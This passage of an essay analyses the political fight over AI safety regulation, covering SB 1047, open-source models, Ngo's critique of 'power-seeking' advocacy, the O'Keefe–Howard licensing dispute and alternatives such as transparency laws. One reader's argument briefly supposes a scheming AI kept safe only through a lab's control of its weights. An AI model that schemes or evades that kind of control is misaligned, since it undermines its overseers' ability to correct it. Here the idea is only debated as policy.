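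The personal accounts are weak evidence that the campaigns cost safety advocates goodwill, because people who describe changing their minds, or watching others do so, talk about open source. But the industry's campaign also concentrated on open source. Even with a good survey, it would have been hard to distinguish researchers who had read the bill and disliked it from those who had only read Y Combinator's letter.

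## Could advocates have pursued the same aims with less hostility?

Some critics of the safety campaigns also feared advanced AI and wanted laws against catastrophic risk, but thought advocates had made more enemies than necessary. Others in the same circles replied that any law strong enough to matter would have provoked hostility.

### Ngo on power and resistance

Richard Ngo made the best-known version of the criticism in July 2024, when he worked at OpenAI and California's legislature was still amending SB 1047. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, and try to stop the release of model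 weights. Ngo thought nobody could achieve much without some of this, but that the safety movement did it more than most advocacy groups because its members feel great urgency, judge actions by their results and concentrate on a narrow elite.

Outsiders cannot check motives, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo thought this was sensible, because people often invent good reasons for seeking power after the fact. But it means people may reject a policy even when the argument for it is sound. In the licensing dispute, for example, better evidence of AI's power would not have reassured Howard, because he thought powerful AI made licensing more dangerous.

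Ngo suggested that advocates put more effort into informing the public and into ways of preventing any group, including their own, from gaining too much control. He also wanted them to stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome. In his view, people who think this way try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and when they meet resistance, they become more worried and seek more control.

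In the replies, he gave more specific advice: advocates should write proposals that would be useless in about a fifth of the scenarios they feared, or that left a fifth of the work to other people, because covering the last fifth provokes far more opposition than the rest. His main example was open source. He said that anyone who thought the most likely disaster would begin in a large laboratory or a government should more or less ignore open models. He expected governments, the public and even the laboratories to want regulation within a few years, unless advocates had by then turned the issue into a referendum on open source.

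Leaving open models out of a bill is a bet that a narrower law is more likely to pass. Suppose a law that covers every danger has a 30% chance of passing, and that each law removes whatever danger it covers. If open models account for 20% of the danger, a law that exempts them is the better bet when its chance of passing is above 37.5%, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The exemption might well have improved a bill's chances that much. But for an advocate who expects 60% of the danger to come from open models, the narrower law's chance would have to be above 75%, two and a half times that of the broader law.

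Ngo accepted that some people had reason to keep opposing open source, including those whose fears resembled the ones in a paper by Hendrycks on natural selection among AIs. He thought they were wrong about the danger. If Hendrycks still held the views in that paper, Ngo's advice gave him, one of SB 1047's most prominent backers, no reason to change the bill.

Another reader asked why Ngo pictured open-source developers as small groups of hackers when the largest supplier of open weights was Meta, whose newest model rivalled the best closed ones. This is a serious problem for the advice, because advocates could not regulate all the large laboratories, including Meta, and also ignore open source. They would have had to either cover Meta, which would have angered the people who used its models, or exempt one of the few companies able to train a frontier model.

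### Objections from other safety advocates

Several readers complained that Ngo had not disclosed in the post that he worked at OpenAI. He then added a note disclosing this and saying that the company had not reviewed the post. One reader suspected that OpenAI would benefit if the safety community had little influence. Another said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to restrain companies like OpenAI, which was itself seeking enormous power. Ngo replied that the public already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it.

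His job at OpenAI is a good reason to check his argument, but his advice did not obviously serve the company. He wanted advocates to concentrate on the large laboratories, including OpenAI, and to leave its open-source competitors alone.

Another objection was that Ngo had no data. One reader asked how he knew that the safety movement sought power more than environmental groups such as the Sierra Club did, and Ngo admitted he was not sure. Another reader cited the Gates Foundation, which asks other billionaires for money and lobbies governments, as evidence that people tolerate some kinds of power-seeking.

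Ngo and another reader also argued about effective accelerationism, the movement Guillaume Verdon founded. Ngo believed that attacks on open source had given a scattering of anonymous accounts an enemy, which helped turn them into an organised political force. He had seen flags that dared the government to come and take people's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and he knew several libertarians whom SB 1047 had pushed toward the movement. The other reader replied that accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, so they would have fought any law that slowed it down.

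Ngo's evidence is thin. The flags were a protest against controls on computing, which would restrict closed laboratories too, so the flags do not show that the grievance was about open source. The libertarians are better evidence, but there were only a few, and Ngo did not say they were machine learning researchers.

One reader agreed with Ngo that advocates had picked the fight over open source too early, but expected that fight to be necessary eventually. The reader thought a laboratory might be able to use a scheming AI safely as long as it kept control of the model, and that publishing the weights would end that control.

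A later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero. The reviewer thought Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation in the United States once a subject is politically prominent, at least without electoral reform. This may be true of AI policy in general, but it explains little about SB 1047. Wiener, Newsom, Lofgren and Pelosi are all Democrats, so the fight over the bill did not follow party lines.

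In an earlier comment about campaigns to pause AI, Ngo had described the movement he wanted. In his favourite scenario, safety advocates would know more about the newest models than anyone else, and the brightest young researchers would keep coming to them to talk about the technology. CAIS had been working toward something similar by offering workshops and free computing power. Ngo feared that campaigning for a pause would create a culture that repelled such people. Some advocates felt guilty about paying for ChatGPT, and Ngo asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people boycotting computers.

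A reader argued that the reverse of Ngo's comparison was also possible. A friendly research community might make progress too slowly to prevent a disaster, or draw talented people into work that made AI more dangerous, while campaigners might build a broad coalition and win new laws, as environmentalists had. Ngo replied that he had exaggerated to make a point, and that advocacy could be valuable. The objection applies to the whole dispute, because researchers' goodwill matters to advocates mainly as a way to reduce the danger. An advocate who expects catastrophe within a few years could reasonably give up much of that goodwill for a law that works.

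### The argument over Howard

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the published version of a 2024 talk, Ngo described two fears about AI. Some people fear that it will let small groups do enormous harm, so they want central control. Others fear that a few people will control AI, so they want to spread it widely. To reconcile the two groups, Ngo wanted rules with checks and balances that both could trust, as in a constitution. He thought that an agency with the power to veto new models would not be enough.

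One commenter, probably the pseudonymous forum member JWS, agreed, and wrote that advocates had caused "completely unnecessary polarisation" by failing to appreciate open-source developers' fear of concentrated power. The commenter thought some tension was inevitable, but not as much as there had been. The comment began by praising Ngo's 2024 post, which JWS had also praised that December.

The reply came from a forum user named Cullen, who called himself a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He is almost certainly Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's six lead authors, who was then at OpenAI. His profile mentions past work at OpenAI and a position at the O'Keefe Family Foundation.

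O'Keefe denied that the paper had ignored Howard, since it acknowledged each of Howard's major points near the end. He thought Howard was the one who had escalated, by associating the paper with "elite panic" and with a retreat from the Enlightenment. The commenter did not think Howard had meant the paper itself, but O'Keefe was right about the text, because Howard's abstract said that licensing proposals risked "rolling back the societal gains of the Enlightenment".

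O'Keefe still thought the essay had done good by making people consider the trade-offs, and he often cited it. He wrote that "people being mad at you is the price of trying to influence policy." He believed Howard was angry because he found the policy itself morally outrageous, and would have been angry however politely it was drafted.

The commenter replied that a brief acknowledgement was not enough for someone who considered concentrated power the central issue. After listening again to parts of a July 2023 seminar where both men had spoken, the commenter had much more sympathy for Howard's position. The commenter accepted that some open-source developers would have been angry anyway, but thought that advocates could have influenced how angry they became and might have found other allies.

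O'Keefe remembered the seminar differently. In his account, Howard arrived 10 to 20 minutes late and missed much of the presentation. When the panel asked whether he would still publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote, Howard said that AI was not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe thought this avoided the question of what to do if Howard was wrong. O'Keefe also rejected the idea that the paper came from people who did not care about concentrated power, since his own first major publication in the field had been about that danger. But he agreed that the paper should have said more about it.

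He argued more broadly that researchers should not begin with a compromise. If they soften every proposal to avoid making enemies, nobody learns the best case for the policy, and the debate drifts toward an unprincipled middle or toward whoever refused to soften their position. He preferred the ordinary academic virtues of being polite, admitting uncertainty, reporting contrary opinions and inviting disagreement.

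O'Keefe admitted that he was emotionally invested, but the evidence about Howard supports him. Howard's abstract called for "openness, humility and broad consultation", and Anderljung and colleagues had consulted him before they published. Howard rejected the policy because it would keep the strongest models from the public. A longer discussion of concentrated power might have made his essay gentler, but it probably would not have changed his conclusion.

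This defence works for a research paper, because researchers learn something when a colleague states a controversial idea in full. It does not work for everything that safety advocates did. Nobody learned anything from the ambiguous shutdown clause in the first draft of SB 1047, or from the reassurances CAIS gave open-source developers while proposing a threshold that GPT-3 would have crossed. Other developers might also have reacted differently from Howard, because few people had committed themselves so publicly to open access.

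### Toner on dynamism

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, gave a related warning in a 2025 essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*. She borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, which lets many people experiment, compete and criticise one another, and stasis, which relies on central control to keep the future predictable. Toner took the risks of advanced AI seriously, but worried that many popular ways to reduce them would lead to stasis. She wanted safety advocates to look for remedies compatible with dynamism.

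Ngo's post was mainly about strategy. He feared that seeking control would provoke resistance and fail. Toner's worry would remain even if nobody resisted, because a successful licensing system might still leave too much power in too few hands. Howard had made a similar point in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues thanked all three for feedback on their paper, so they knew several people who worried about centralised power.

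The trial and error that dynamists favor works only if society can survive its errors, and a developer who publishes dangerous weights cannot take them back. Dynamists therefore still have to explain who will find the dangers in an open model before its release, and what happens once they are found.

### Regulating only deployment

Howard and Ng asked for laws that regulate the use of AI in products and services but don't restrict the publishing of model weights. Such a law would have answered their main objection to SB 1047. It would also have suited Ganguli, who had told Newsom to regulate uses of AI.

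Regulating only AI products, and not the models behind them, would have given up more safety than any other alternative. No company would have had to test a model before publishing it or protect its weights from theft during training. The law would also not have covered models that a company used only internally, where people who fear losing control of AI expect some of the worst dangers. If the rules for products were strict, a company with a risky model might have found it cheaper to publish the weights than to sell access to the model.

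Regulating deployment might also have created new opponents. Many founders had signed the letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, which put almost no duties on the many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. A law on deployment could have made those start-ups responsible for what their products did, so advocates might have lost some of them while winning over some professors.

### Requiring transparency

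A law like SB 53 gives up the power to stop a release, even if the company has found a serious danger. It still helps outsiders notice a reckless company and gives lawmakers evidence that might justify a stronger law later.

The critics' stated reasons suggest that a transparency law would have satisfied many of them. Li and Stoica asked for more disclosure in 2024, and Li's working group recommended it the following year. Such a law would not have satisfied Ng, who kept criticising state AI laws in 2025, or the trade groups that opposed SB 53.

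It is less certain that a transparency law would have passed in 2024. Newsom appointed the working group after he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 may have seemed moderate partly because legislators remembered the stricter bill. O'Keefe's warning about starting with a compromise applies here, since the same industry groups might have bargained Wiener down to something weaker if he had opened with SB 53. But he might also have had a law a year earlier, and the bill would not have contained the perjury clause that Y Combinator warned its founders about.

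### Consulting open-source developers first

Consulting open-source developers before drafting a bill need not sacrifice any safety, although it delays the bill and gives opponents more time to organise. Wiener had an opportunity to consult them after he introduced an outline of his intentions in September 2023, five months before SB 1047.

The February text still contained the ambiguous shutdown rule and an overly broad definition of a covered model, despite whatever consultation took place in those months. EleutherAI or Hugging Face could probably have spotted both problems in an afternoon. The legislature took four months to fix them, and Li was still attacking the shutdown rule two months later.

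Early consultation would have removed some of the critics' best arguments and probably some of their suspicion. The main disagreement would have remained, since Mozilla kept warning against the bill after Wiener had met or partly met most of its specific requests.

The licensing paper is a small test of what consultation can achieve. Howard commented on a draft and then wrote the best-known attack on the paper. Sara Hooker was one of its 24 authors, though Anderljung and colleagues noted that authorship did not mean agreeing with every claim. A year later she published the fullest case against compute thresholds, but she suggested ways to improve them rather than calling for their abolition. Two people are too few to show that taking part explains the difference in their responses, and Hooker may have been more open to regulation from the start.

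Consultation also depends on critics being willing to take part. When JWS complained in 2024 that safety advocates had not answered 1a3orn's essays, another forum member pointed to two public offers to talk with 1a3orn, who appeared to have answered neither. One came from Jeffrey Ladish, who had wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2.

### Publishing the thresholds

CAIS could have told its newsletter readers that its proposed rules would apply from 10²³ FLOP. Disclosing this would not have reduced the rules' safety benefit, because they would have covered the same models either way. The drawback would have been political, since more developers would have objected sooner.

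The Center for AI Policy took this approach and did not win over its critics. But Larsen was able to correct his definition soon after the launch, and nobody could fairly accuse him of hiding it. CAIS later received the same kind of criticism from people who had found the number themselves.

That discovery also damaged advocates' reputation among people who shared their concerns. JWS wrote in 2024 that nobody had given a good answer to 1a3orn's list of proposed bans, and that anyone who might criminalise existing open models needed much better evidence. He or she named Howard and Hooker among those growing frustrated with the field. By then the thresholds on the list were months old, and several of the groups had raised theirs or moved to other proposals.

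Publishing a threshold would not have persuaded anyone who thought it too low. Howard would have opposed a licence requirement at either 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A professor who used Llama 2 and had no settled view of regulation might have reacted differently to the higher number, because it would have exempted that model. CAIS had spent two years trying to reach researchers like her.
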